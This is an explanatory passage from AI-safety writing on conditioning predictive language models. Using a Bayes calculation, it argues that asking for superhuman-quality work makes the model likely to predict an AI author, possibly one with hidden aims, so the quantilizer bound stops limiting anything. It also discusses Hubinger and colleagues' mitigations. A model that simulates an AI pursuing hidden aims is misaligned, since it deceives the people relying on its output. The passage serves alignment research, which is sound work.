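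The same Bayes calculation applies here. Suppose a predictor's prior is that AIs write one research report in 1,000. If 1 percent of human reports and 10 percent of AI reports reach expert quality, a request for expert quality gives about a 1 percent chance of an AI author. If one human report in a million and one AI report in 100 reach superhuman quality, a request for superhuman quality gives a 91 percent chance. About one report in 91,000 would reach superhuman quality, so the quantilizer bound no longer limits anything.

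Experiments support the first step of this argument. Chess-GPT's weak play after random openings and the reply to the Bongcloud in Carlini's test suggest that models adjust their predictions to the kind of author the text implies. AI-written text has become far more common since 2023, which makes an AI author a more plausible guess.

The later steps are still only an argument. An AI author isn't necessarily harmful. For example, a chess model trained on both human and engine games and asked to play at a 3500 rating should imitate the engines, which would only make it play better. The danger depends on whether the predictor treats hidden aims as likely in a capable AI, and whether it can predict such an AI well enough to carry those aims out.

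Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing circumstances that make a human author more likely, such as a world without advanced AI, and asking only for work that humans could plausibly have done. The second precaution keeps the request closer to the training data, but it rules out the superhuman work that was the reason for asking.
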